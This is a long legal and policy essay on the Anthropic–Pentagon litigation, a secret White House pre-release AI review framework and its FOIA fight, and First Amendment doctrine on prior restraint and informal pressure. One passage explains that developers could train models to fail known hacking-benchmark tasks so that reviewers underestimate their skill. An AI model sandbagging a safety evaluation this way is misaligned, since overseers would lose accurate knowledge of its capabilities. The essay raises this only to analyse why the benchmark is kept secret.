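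The two statutes explain part of the split, but not why the judges differ on the First Amendment, which is the same in both courts. One reason is that Katsas was reviewing only the § 4713 exclusion, while Lin was reviewing Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's commercial ban, the hardest measures to justify on security grounds. The judges also described the speech differently. Katsas, in his summary of the ruling, asked whether the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic's support for AI regulation. Lin asked whether it was punishing the company's public criticism of the Pentagon during the dispute. A judge could answer no to the first question and yes to the second.

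In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. CCIA, a technology trade association, fears that contractors no longer know what counts as a supply-chain risk (*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026).

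On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic says the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive". The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are too few for a reliable forecast, but they show that the September decision may not be final.

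### What the civil-liberties groups argued

EFF, FIRE, the Cato Institute and two other groups filed their first joint brief on 12 March, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. EFF says the Pentagon acted to punish "an uncooperative company", not out of legitimate concern for national security. It sees the sanctions as a warning to every other company to do as the government wishes. But declining to cooperate is not necessarily speech, and this difficulty later divided the courts.

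The Cato Institute argues that the lawsuits are rightly about due process and free speech, and that Congress should decide how the military may use AI. A supporter of autonomous weapons could accept that position, so the coalition did not need to agree with Anthropic about weapons or surveillance.

CDT took part in the case through a joint brief with the ACLU, and the D.C. Circuit lists Samir Jain among the lawyers on it. Jain was therefore involved in the case, and may have had it in mind, when he gave his June warning about punishment, two weeks after the court heard Anthropic's appeal.

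More than 30 former defence officials and technology-policy leaders, including CDT's chief executive, Alexandra Givens, argued in a letter to Congress that § 3252 exists to keep foreign adversaries out of military systems. They wrote that using it against an American company for keeping its safeguards would set a "dangerous precedent", according to Protect Democracy. This objection holds even if Hegseth's only concern was the contract, and Lin later accepted much of it. The objection is weaker against § 4713, which Congress did not limit to adversaries.

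Dozens of OpenAI and Google employees also filed a brief supporting Anthropic, in their personal capacity. They argued that the designation would discourage experts from debating the risks of AI. Their support is more telling than that of Anthropic's usual allies because their employers compete with Anthropic and stood to gain from its exclusion.

### From a contract to a model review

As a customer, the Pentagon had a genuine interest in whether Claude would do what commanders asked. A reviewer who tests a model's hacking skill before release has no such interest, and so has less excuse to penalise a company over its terms of use and fewer occasions to quarrel with it.

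Many of the same officials are involved, however. The Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, which designed the review, all ordered an end to the use of Anthropic's products after the announcements of 27 February, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicised his department's decision himself. Michael is also building the White House task force's system for reporting security failures, and companies might well be less candid in their reports because he once counted another company's press statements as a security risk.

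The agencies that carried out the president's February order did not necessarily share his hostility to Anthropic. Within weeks, some of the government was cooperating with the company. White House officials discussed joint work on Mythos with Amodei in April, and the press reported that the NSA had begun using the model. This suggests that career staff would probably test a model honestly unless told otherwise. The danger is that someone at the top will tell them otherwise, since agencies obeyed the February order within hours.

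The dispute is stronger evidence that officials will punish a company for refusing a demand than for expressing an opinion. Even on Katsas's reading, the Pentagon responded to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term with a measure that Congress designed to counter sabotage and manipulation, when it could have ended the contract. This matters for the review programme, which is voluntary only if companies are free to refuse. The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 raise the same concern because, by the administration's account, they followed Anthropic's refusal to withdraw a model. Both episodes involve the same company, so they cannot show how often officials would treat others this way.

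### What a mistreated company could do in court

A company that believes a reviewer has punished it would probably have less evidence of retaliation than Anthropic had. Lin relied heavily on two furious posts and a memo that complained about the press. She distinguished a 2026 case in which the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above her, upheld an order affecting federal employees' unions. That order contained no retaliatory language, and hostile remarks in an accompanying sheet of talking points were not enough to condemn it. An official who delays a model by telephone and cites only "national security" may leave no retaliatory statement for the company to quote.

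Officials could also use Katsas's reasoning as a defence. A reviewer could ask a developer to change a safeguard or delay a launch and then say that any penalty was for refusing the request. The developer would have to show that the request was a pretext, for instance by proving that a rival with a similar model never received such a request.

The company would have one legal advantage over Anthropic. When the government manages its own contracts, courts apply a more lenient test that weighs its interests as a customer against the contractor's right to speak. Government lawyers conceded before Lin that this test does not cover actions outside a contract. A reviewer holding back a commercial product is acting as a regulator, so the ordinary test should apply.

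Due process may help less against a quiet delay. Lin found that Anthropic was entitled to a hearing because the government had both damaged its reputation and taken away its legal right to compete for federal work. A quiet delay carries no public stigma, and a company that agreed to wait may struggle to say which right it lost. Winning on procedure may not bring quick relief either. In August the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon should have given the technology company Hesai notice before listing it as a Chinese military company, but the court left the label in place while the Pentagon reconsidered.

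The June order creates no enforceable rights, so the choice of court depends on which other legal authority officials use. Some statutes restrict judicial review, but Lawfare notes that under the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Webster v. Doe*, constitutional claims usually survive such restrictions unless Congress has clearly excluded them. Some court is therefore likely to hear a retaliation claim.

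Court relief may come too late. Judge Lin suspended the sanctions challenged in her court 17 days after Anthropic sued, fast enough to matter in a 30-day review. The D.C. Circuit refused interim relief and took 200 days to decide. Based on the estimate in *Out of Control* of how long a model lasts, a developer that waited 200 days would lose between two-fifths and two-thirds of its model's commercial life, even if it won.

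## Secret criteria and unequal treatment

To prove that officials invented a reason for delaying its model, a company would have to show what standard they claimed to apply and how they treated comparable models, both of which are secret in the 30-day review. Suppose officials clear one company's model in a week but hold a rival's similar model for the full 30 days. If a published rule required reviewers to hold every model above a certain score, a court could check whether the held model scored above it and the cleared model below. Without such a rule, officials can justify either decision by saying, perhaps truthfully, that the models differed in ways they cannot discuss.

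A lawsuit can give a company access to some of the government's files, as Anthropic's did in California. But a plaintiff generally has to allege specific facts that make retaliation plausible before a judge will let it search those files for evidence of a motive, and a company whose reviewer stops answering emails would have very few such facts.

### What outsiders know about the framework

The framework that officials finished in August is a seven-page Word document dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). Almost everything else that outsiders know about it comes from leaks. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies can see the details. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) describes an industry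 worry that other companies will stay out because they don't know what they would be joining. That would be a serious problem for a security programme that depends on volunteers.

The leaks leave most practical questions open, including what counts as a "state-of-the-art" model or a "national-security risk". Open models appear to fall outside the framework, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). This is odd on security grounds, because a developer can switch off a hosted model that turns out to be dangerous but cannot recall weights that people have already copied. A check before release is therefore most useful for open models. Some in the industry also fear that customers will shift towards closed models because those look "government-approved".

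The June order limits the government's access to 30 days. But De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that nobody has defined when the clock starts, what would justify an extension, or what happens when time runs out. Outsiders also don't know whether a model can pass or fail, who qualifies as a trusted partner, or whether an allied government could be one.

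Outsiders may be losing another source of information. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, notes that within days of Trump signing the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. Those assessments let outsiders see how a government tester rated different companies' models.

On 3 August, the day the White House announced that the framework was complete, five Democratic senators, including Adam Schiff and Mark Warner, sent six senior officials a letter with nine questions (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They asked how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger while treating developers with comparable models consistently. They also asked what legal authority officials rely on when they informally tell a developer to change a model, especially if they mention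 export controls as the alternative, and how they record such demands. The question about records is probably the most useful, because unrecorded demands would be the hardest for a company to prove.

The senators accepted that the administration may have been responding to real security concerns in June. They also worried that customers who can't predict when an American model will become unavailable will switch to Chinese ones. They asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

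On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and CDT led 28 organisations in asking Trump to publish the framework. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some portions for security, but not the standards, requirements, structure or operational details. They added that a framework shared only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models. The letter did not ask the government to stop reviewing models.

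### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

Protect Democracy had meanwhile tried to get the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which entitles anyone to federal records unless an exemption applies. On 7 August it sent requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the export-control bureau (BIS). It asked for the framework's text, the names of participating companies and the legal authority for the programme. It also asked about the terms, participants and authority for GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the June order had called for.

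The agencies had ten days to decide whether to expedite the group's records request. *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany* (El-Mallawany, 2026), a sworn statement by the group's counsel, lists what they did instead. The cyber director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days. The science office asked her to paste the request into an email because it could not accept attachments. The Treasury and BIS had not acknowledged the request by 1 September, when the group sued. The group had asked for the records before 30 September, when a 2015 law on sharing cyber-threat information was due to expire. GOLD EAGLE depends on that law, and the group wanted Congress to see how the administration was using it before voting on a renewal.

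By mid-September the science office had released 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found them almost entirely blacked out. He learned little from them except that Michael Kratsios, who runs the science office, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

On 15 September the two sides told the court that Protect Democracy had narrowed its request. It now sought the framework, GOLD EAGLE's terms, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes this as an agreement, which did not produce the documents. On 30 October the cyber director's office, writing for all four defendants, refused to release any part of the 30 records it had found. It did supply an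 index of them, which Bot Mutiny summarised:

| Withheld record | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security; the 2015 information-sharing law; internal deliberations and legal privilege |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberations and legal privilege |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners, dated 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

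Some of these grounds look stronger than others. Companies usually keep customer lists confidential, and publishing the names of trusted partners would also let attackers learn who already has the strongest defensive tools. Legal privilege fits a draft order that officials discussed with government lawyers, but less so a finished framework that officials have gone through with the companies it concerns.

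The national-security exemption covers only properly classified information, but the White House official who defended the secrecy in August implied that the framework was unclassified. The government may have classified some of it later, which the rules allow under stricter conditions, or the official may have been speaking loosely. A judge can read the records in private to find out, though judges tend to defer to the executive on national security. Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the exemptions in the documents it reviewed for its 6 November article.

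### Frazier's four tests

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, proposed four tests for this kind of power in a Cato Institute post on 13 June, the day after Lutnick restricted Anthropic's models. He asks whether rules are public, whether people can know them in advance, whether officials have legal authority, and whether they treat like cases alike. The first two tests come from the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who argued in *The Morality of Law* (1964) that a system which completely fails to meet such requirements does not deserve to be called law. Frazier was writing about the export controls, but his tests also suit the review programme.

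A defender of the programme could reply that tests for laws don't apply to a voluntary arrangement. That holds only if companies can decline without repercussions, and Kessler's July remark about his bureau's tools for restricting models makes it harder to believe that they can.

Frazier's test for publicity is whether the affected party knows the rules. The programme comes closest to passing for the biggest companies, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. But the review also affects smaller developers and customers waiting for a model, who have seen nothing. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Nolan that the administration seemed likely to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than its predecessor had. He called it de facto licensing behind closed doors.

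Developers can get some advance notice by asking whether an unfinished model is covered. They would have an answer before launch, though perhaps not before paying for the training. The dates in the government's index show a more serious problem. By 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, officials were already telling companies which partners they had cleared, so they were deciding who could use a powerful model before they had finished the rules. The models arrived before any rules could have been ready, which is a fair excuse for the decisions in June but not for keeping the rules private since then.

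Legal authority depends on whether the review is really voluntary. The June order cites the Constitution and federal law in general terms and names no statute as the basis for the review. An essay in Just Security argues that courts would immediately block a permitting scheme without plausible statutory backing. That seems too confident, because it is much harder for a court to strike down an expectation that companies have learned to meet than a written permit requirement.

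According to the index, when Protect Democracy asked for the legal basis of the framework, the only record the government identified was the draft executive order from May. A legal analysis of the finished framework may exist elsewhere, perhaps at the Justice Department, which the group did not sue. If none exists, the administration built the programme without writing down why it was lawful.

Outsiders cannot check whether the review treats comparable models equally, because they cannot see which models went through it, how long each took or what officials asked developers to change. Frazier could check this for the export controls because he could see that Lutnick had restricted one company's models and left comparable ones on sale. Comparing two models fairly also requires their scores on the same test, and the government has classified the test.

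### Favouritism in choosing trusted partners

By choosing trusted partners, officials can reward friends as well as punish critics. A bank that gets a model early can repair its systems before a rival knows what to look for, and a software company can start building products on the model. De Mooy says roughly 100 organisations have access, with no published criteria for joining them, and calls this "industrial policy without accountability".

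According to the index, the names of trusted partners come from confidential customer lists that companies submitted to the cyber director's office, so it seems that developers propose partners and officials clear them. This limits favouritism somewhat, since officials would find it easier to remove a name than to add a friend the developer has never dealt with. It also disadvantages organisations that aren't already customers, so university researchers and small firms may never reach the list that officials consider.

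The Center for American Progress imagines the administration secretly deciding, before an election, that the Republican National Committee is a trusted partner and the Democratic National Committee is not. There is no evidence that any official has considered this. But the administration could easily find an excuse to give a party committee early access, because the partner phase is meant to help likely targets defend themselves, and Russian military intelligence broke into the Democratic committee's computers in 2016.

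The think tank says early access could give one side a significant advantage on election day. The advantage would probably be small for ordinary campaigning, since the limited preview of GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days and other capable models were already on sale. It could be larger for security, because an attacker could do serious damage in 13 days to a party still waiting for access.

The developer would presumably know which names officials had struck out, so the exclusions would not be completely secret. But a developer that expects to submit its next model within months has a good reason to keep quiet, and the excluded party might never learn that anyone had considered it.

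In another of the think tank's hypotheticals, the president holds back one company's model but lets a competitor release its own, perhaps a competitor in which he or his family has invested. Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026) also suggests that money could affect which AI companies and customers get favourable treatment, citing a *Wall Street Journal* report that Trump takes a close personal interest in how much companies donate to his political causes. Neither source shows that this has happened in the review. A reporter with the partner list could compare it with known donations in an afternoon. A match would not prove bribery, because large companies are more likely both to donate and to run something worth protecting.

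### Why the government wants a secret benchmark

Hickok, who is otherwise very critical of the order, gives the best reason for classifying the benchmark. Adversaries could study a public benchmark to work out which attacks the government can and can't detect. A hacking benchmark consists of specific tasks, such as breaking into a particular kind of server. Publishing them would show a foreign intelligence service what American testers think to check, and some tasks may depend on flaws that nobody has repaired.

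Developers could also tune their models to score low on a published test, because a high score brings a model into the review. A developer could train a model to fail the known tasks while leaving most of its hacking skill intact, and the government would then underestimate that skill.

This second argument is hard to reconcile with the claim that the review is voluntary. A developer that can decline has no need to cheat to avoid review. Tuning is a serious problem to the extent that companies feel they must take part if their models are covered, which the administration denies. A developer might still want a low score so that it can tell customers its model falls below the government's threshold.

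The framework probably also contains some details worth hiding. The order calls for terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk, and knowing how agencies store unreleased models would help a thief. That would justify blacking out some paragraphs, but the government claims that it cannot separate out and release any part of the seven pages, and it warned in its letter of "grave damage to national security". It is hard to see how releasing the definition of a covered model, or the date the 30 days begin, could do such damage.

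Jake Taylor, CAISI's founding director, would go further than redaction. According to El-Mallawany's declaration, he argued in August that the government should build public, standardised testing tools, because trusted and independent standards are worth more than the secrecy given up. This is persuasive for general methods, such as how testers set up a trial or count a success, but less so for a working attack on software that hospitals still use.

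### Public triggers with secret tests

De Mooy proposes publishing what triggers a review while keeping the test's contents classified. She takes the idea from export controls, which have long set public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key or the performance of a processor, while officials kept their methods of assessment secret. A company can work out its obligations by comparing its product with the rule, without learning anything about what American codebreakers can do. De Mooy wants AI developers to be able to predict, before they finish training a model, whether the government will want to review it.

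The comparison with encryption makes the proposal look slightly better than it is. An engineer can determine a key's length from the design, but someone has to test a model to measure its hacking skill. A developer can learn from a public trigger such as "can break into a well-defended network without human help" what the government cares about, but not whether its own model qualifies.

The obvious alternative is a trigger that developers can measure in advance, such as the amount of computing used in training, which De Mooy considers. President Biden's 2023 order used a threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations, and the European Union's AI Act uses 10^25. She acknowledges that such thresholds screen for risk but don't define it. Suppose a model needs 2 × 10^26 operations to reach a certain level of hacking skill, and better methods then cut that to a fifth. A new model with the same skill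 would need only 4 × 10^25 and would fall below Biden's threshold. A little extra training afterwards can also add skills without crossing any threshold.

Companies can also design products around public thresholds. After the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in 2022, Nvidia sold Chinese customers a version of its leading chip with slower connections that kept it within the published limits. The government tightened the rule a year later. The episode supports the government's fear that companies will game published criteria, but the damage was limited because officials could see what Nvidia had done and amend the rule.

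De Mooy proposes using a public numerical threshold only to decide who should contact the government, and pairing it with capability tests, checks for later changes to a model, and a power to update the criteria. This seems right. A developer flagged by mistake would face only an enquiry, and the classified test could then separate dangerous models from those that are merely large. Publishing the threshold would give up very little secrecy, since knowing that the government looks at every model above a certain size would not help anyone attack a power grid. The threshold would also work for companies that were never invited to the White House.

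Publishing the trigger would settle only who enters the review. Officials could still review one company's model faster than another's, or remove a critic's customers from the partner list. De Mooy separately asks for published access criteria and time limits, and there is no apparent security argument against publishing those. The scores are a harder problem because a company whose model the NSA held back cannot check any NSA claim that a rival's model fell just short of the threshold. Checking it would require someone with a security clearance, access to both results and no stake in either company.

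## Free speech: blocking a model and pressing for changes in what it says

Secret criteria also raise a First Amendment problem, because American courts are especially suspicious of officials who can withhold permission to speak without following a published standard. A reviewer could interfere with speech by blocking a model's release, or by allowing it only if the company changed the model's answers on political subjects. Courts would judge the ban under the law of prior restraint, and the demand for changes under the law on "jawboning", informal government pressure on a private company to change what it says or carries.

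### When a blocked release is a prior restraint

A prior restraint is a government bar on speech before publication, rather than a penalty afterwards. A newspaper that prints a libel may have to pay damages, but a judge will rarely forbid it to print the story. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop two newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government had to show that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". The government's best-known win came in 1979, when a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court ruled on it.

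Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, call such a ban a "classic" prior restraint. They distinguish it from a licensing scheme, which requires people to get a permit before they speak and which courts may uphold if the procedures are fair. Mark and Scher both work for organisations concerned with the dangers of advanced AI and want approval rules that will survive a lawsuit, so they have little reason to exaggerate developers' rights.

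The leading case on procedure is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, showed a film without first submitting it to the state's board of censors. Maryland admitted that the board would have approved the film, but convicted him anyway. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction. States could still review films in advance, but the censor had to prove that a film was unprotected, and either grant the licence or go to court within a short, fixed period. Any court review also had to be quick. Later cases added that the law must give officials clear standards.

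| What the cases require | The 30-day review | The June export controls on Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Clear standards | A classified benchmark and an unpublished framework | A letter that did not explain why the controls were necessary |
| A short, fixed deadline | 30 days for government access, but no limit on the partner phase | No end date; Lutnick withdrew the last controls after 18 days |
| The government goes to court and carries the burden of proof | No; the company would have to sue | No; a customer sued |
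| A prompt ruling | No procedure for one | Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after the customer sued |

The 30-day review would be hard to defend as a licensing scheme, but under the June order it isn't one. A developer that willingly lends its model to the government has lost no right to speak. A developer that delays release because it fears export controls has a stronger argument, based on *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). In that case, a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it thought unsuitable for young people. It thanked the distributors in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers then visited to ask what they had done about the lists. The Supreme Court treated this as an unconstitutional system of prior restraint, although the commission could not ban books and had never formally ordered anyone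 to do anything.

Kessler said in July that his export-control bureau has "tools" for developers who stay outside the review. His remark is a milder version of the commission's reminder. He was answering a question from Congress and did not name a company, so a court would probably want more evidence.

The government could also argue that *Freedman* does not apply. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that the *Freedman* procedures are not required for permit schemes that ignore the content of speech, such as permits for large gatherings in a park. Mark and Scher think a licensing scheme built on neutral safety tests might qualify for this exception. But *Thomas* still required standards definite enough to guide the official and let a court check the decision. An unpublished framework could fail even this easier test.

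### The encryption cases

Prior restraint matters only if an AI model is speech, or at least a means of speech. The argument for treating it that way goes back to the 1990s, when the US government treated strong encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle with a paper explaining it. Officials told him he needed a licence even to post the program online, and he sued with EFF's help.

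A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code, the version of a program that people write and read, is speech. In May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel agreed, two to one, and held that the export rules were a prior restraint without the *Freedman* safeguards, because officials had almost unlimited discretion, applicants could wait indefinitely, and no court could review a refusal. The decision is a very strong precedent for an AI developer challenging export controls on its model.

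But the ruling is no longer precedent. In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government loosened the encryption rules a few months later, and the rehearing never took place. Mark and Scher describe the appeals ruling as persuasive rather than binding, which gives a withdrawn opinion too much weight. A judge may still find the reasoning convincing, but no court has to follow it.

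A 2000 Sixth Circuit ruling offers firmer support. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It also told the lower court to consider what the code could do when weighing the government's reasons for restricting it. EFF is therefore right that the 1990s litigation helped establish that "code is speech", but that principle does not by itself defeat an export control. EFF also argues that officials imposed the controls on Anthropic unilaterally and "without clear and fair standards". This argument is closer to *Freedman* and probably stronger.

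### Source code, weights and answers

Under the First Amendment, a court could treat an AI model's source code, weights and answers differently, protecting one and not another. Developers write the source code to train and run the model. Training produces the weights, and the finished model produces answers when someone uses it.

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the code used to train and run a model, as it protected Junger's programs, because engineers write that code in languages such as Python and discuss it with one another. Mark and Scher add that a company's commercial code might get less protection than a student's, because the encryption plaintiffs were taking part in academic debate.

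They think the weights are probably unprotected because nobody reads a trillion numbers to learn the author's opinion. They compare weights to object code, which only a machine uses. They write that the Ninth Circuit denied protection to object code in Bernstein's case, but the panel left that question open. Their comparison is also weak because the government could not ban a film disc on the ground that people can't read its data. A player turns that data into a film, and a computer similarly turns weights into text. But unlike the film's author, who chose every scene, a developer does not know most of what its model will write. A researcher who publishes weights so that others can study them has a better claim to be communicating than a company that keeps its weights secret.

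For a hosted model such as Fable 5, whose weights the developer never publishes, the free-speech question is mainly about the model's answers. Mark and Scher doubt that courts will give a model speech rights of its own, but they expect courts to protect people who use one to express themselves. A voter who drafts a letter to a newspaper with a chatbot's help is still speaking. The user also has rights as a reader. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the rights of the people receiving the mail, so a reader may have a claim even when the source has none.

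The Cato Institute argues that the developer's own speech is also at stake, because AI tools "represent the views and choices of their developers". This argument is most convincing where a company has deliberately decided how its model should handle topics such as abortion or immigration, and much less so for a model's ability to break into servers. Courts have barely begun to decide such claims. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide.

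Some output is hard to call speech. In 2000 the Second Circuit considered a program that told customers when to buy and sell currency futures. Its seller told them to follow the signals without using their own judgement, and the court held that the signals were not protected speech. An AI agent that sends commands to another computer is even less like a letter to a newspaper, and the June order's reviewers are mainly worried about such agents.

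Export controls complicate the free-speech argument because they restrict foreigners. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. Anthropic's customers in Toronto would therefore have had little basis for a free-speech claim in an American court. Foreign students living in Boston do have First Amendment rights, as do Americans who wanted to use the model. The government could reply that Lutnick had not ordered Anthropic to cut off Americans, although cutting off everyone was the only quick way to obey him.

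### Function, national security and TikTok

Courts often accept that software is speech and then let the government restrict it for what it does. In 2001 the Second Circuit upheld an order against Eric Corley, the publisher of a hacker magazine, who had posted a program that unlocks DVDs. The judges agreed that the program communicated something to programmers but found that the law behind the order was directed at the program's ability to unlock discs.

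In such cases, judges apply a less demanding test called "intermediate scrutiny", under which a rule must serve an important public interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. A rule about hacking skill fits this category well, because the reviewer measures whether a model can take over a server, regardless of what it says about the president.

Mark and Scher warn that courts may not see every safety test this way. To find out whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, testers read its answers and judge them by subject. A court could call a rule based on that test a restriction on content. Such a restriction has to pass "strict scrutiny", which means the government must have a compelling reason and restrict no more speech than that reason requires. Governments usually lose under that standard, but in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme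 Court let Congress forbid Americans to train designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful ways of resolving disputes. The Court did not require proof that the training would lead to a particular attack. Mark and Scher argue that a court could accept predictions about AI-assisted weapons on similar grounds.

The Supreme Court's TikTok ruling of January 2025 is the government's most useful recent precedent. Congress had passed a law that would effectively ban the app in the United States unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, sold it. About 170 million Americans used TikTok, many of them to publish their own speech. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law without a dissent. They relied on the risk that China could collect data about American users, and deferred to the government's assessment of that risk. They also allowed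 Congress to name one company in the law, because TikTok's size and its link to a foreign adversary set it apart. Government lawyers could cite that reasoning against the complaint that Lutnick singled out Anthropic.

The ruling only partly supports them. The justices called it narrow, and they were reviewing an act of Congress that followed years of study and gave ByteDance 270 days to sell, whereas Lutnick gave an American company 90 minutes in a private letter. He was also concerned about what the model could tell its users, while the Court upheld the TikTok law because of the data the app could collect about them. After the ruling, President Trump declined to enforce the law for about a year while officials negotiated a sale. A company in ByteDance's position has a strong reason to stay on good terms with the president, whatever the law was meant to achieve.

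The government could probably defend a short delay for a model with exceptional hacking skills if it used published criteria and a court could review the decision quickly. An open-ended block under secret criteria would be much easier to challenge. Both predictions are uncertain because the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech.

### The NSA's request to pause cryptography research

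A related dispute arose over research rather than release. On 3 December 2026 the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their work on cryptography, the mathematics behind encryption. The NSA wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

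Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) replied in a joint statement two days later. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies had told the government, consulted it about what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. They did not announce a pause, and they defended such testing as best practice, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

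It isn't clear whether the companies paused anyway. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration asked the laboratories to pause but that some may not have. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had stopped some work. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) says that on 8 December the NSA pushed back against the reports of a requested pause.

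The NSA may want more than a pause. Two people cited in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) say it is weighing "sweeping restrictions" on AI companies' cryptography research. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* reports that the possible rules include security clearances for sensitive work and limits on commercial users who want to look for weaknesses in encryption. Constantin adds that the government might see findings first. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) describes the measure as a directive that would cut academic researchers off from AI tools for this work, and notes that the NSA's legal authority is unclear.

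Companies may agree to keep dangerous findings to themselves, and Anthropic and OpenAI say they are withholding their methods. But a government order not to publish would be a classic prior restraint. The government would find it hard to meet Stewart's standard for suppressing the mere fact that a weakness exists, because the companies say there is no immediate threat. It would have a better case for suppressing a working method of attack, at least until banks and hospitals had replaced the vulnerable encryption. A ban on research is harder to classify because it stops people from learning something, not from publishing it. Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect academic AI research, and commercial research perhaps less strongly.

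In 1981 a study group formed at the NSA's urging recommended that cryptographers voluntarily send their papers to the agency before publication, and some did. A mathematician who ignored the NSA then risked little, but a similar request is harder for an AI company to refuse because the company depends on the government's goodwill for its next release.

Critics also doubt that restrictions would improve security. Castro (2026) argues in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that limiting the search for vulnerabilities could leave Americans and their government more exposed. Industry leaders and independent experts make a similar argument in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026). The main reply, which VandeHei attributes to intelligence officials, is that China might steal the laboratories' work and use it to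 break encryption sooner. Both sides may be right, since a discovery that helps defenders fix vulnerabilities also helps anyone who steals it before they finish.

VandeHei also writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He doesn't name the models or give reasons for the decisions, and he broadly approves of the NSA's involvement. If his account is accurate, officials have been acting as a licensing board, which would make *Freedman* much more relevant than the June order's text suggests.

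### What the law says about informal pressure

A request becomes unlawful when an official backs it with a threat in order to suppress speech. The Supreme Court explained this rule in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo ran New York's financial regulator in 2018, when a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida. According to the NRA's complaint, she met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's and told them she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups.

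The justices held unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a speaker and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they may not coerce a private company to punish or suppress views they dislike. To tell persuasion from coercion, courts consider the official's words and tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences.

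A reviewer holding a company's unreleased model clearly has power over the company. Suppose the reviewer remarks that approval would be easier if the model were less critical of tariffs. The reviewer is offering a favour, as Vullo allegedly did to the insurers, but a court would probably treat the offer as coercion. The reviewer could ask for a stronger block on malware requests without raising this problem, provided that security was the real reason.

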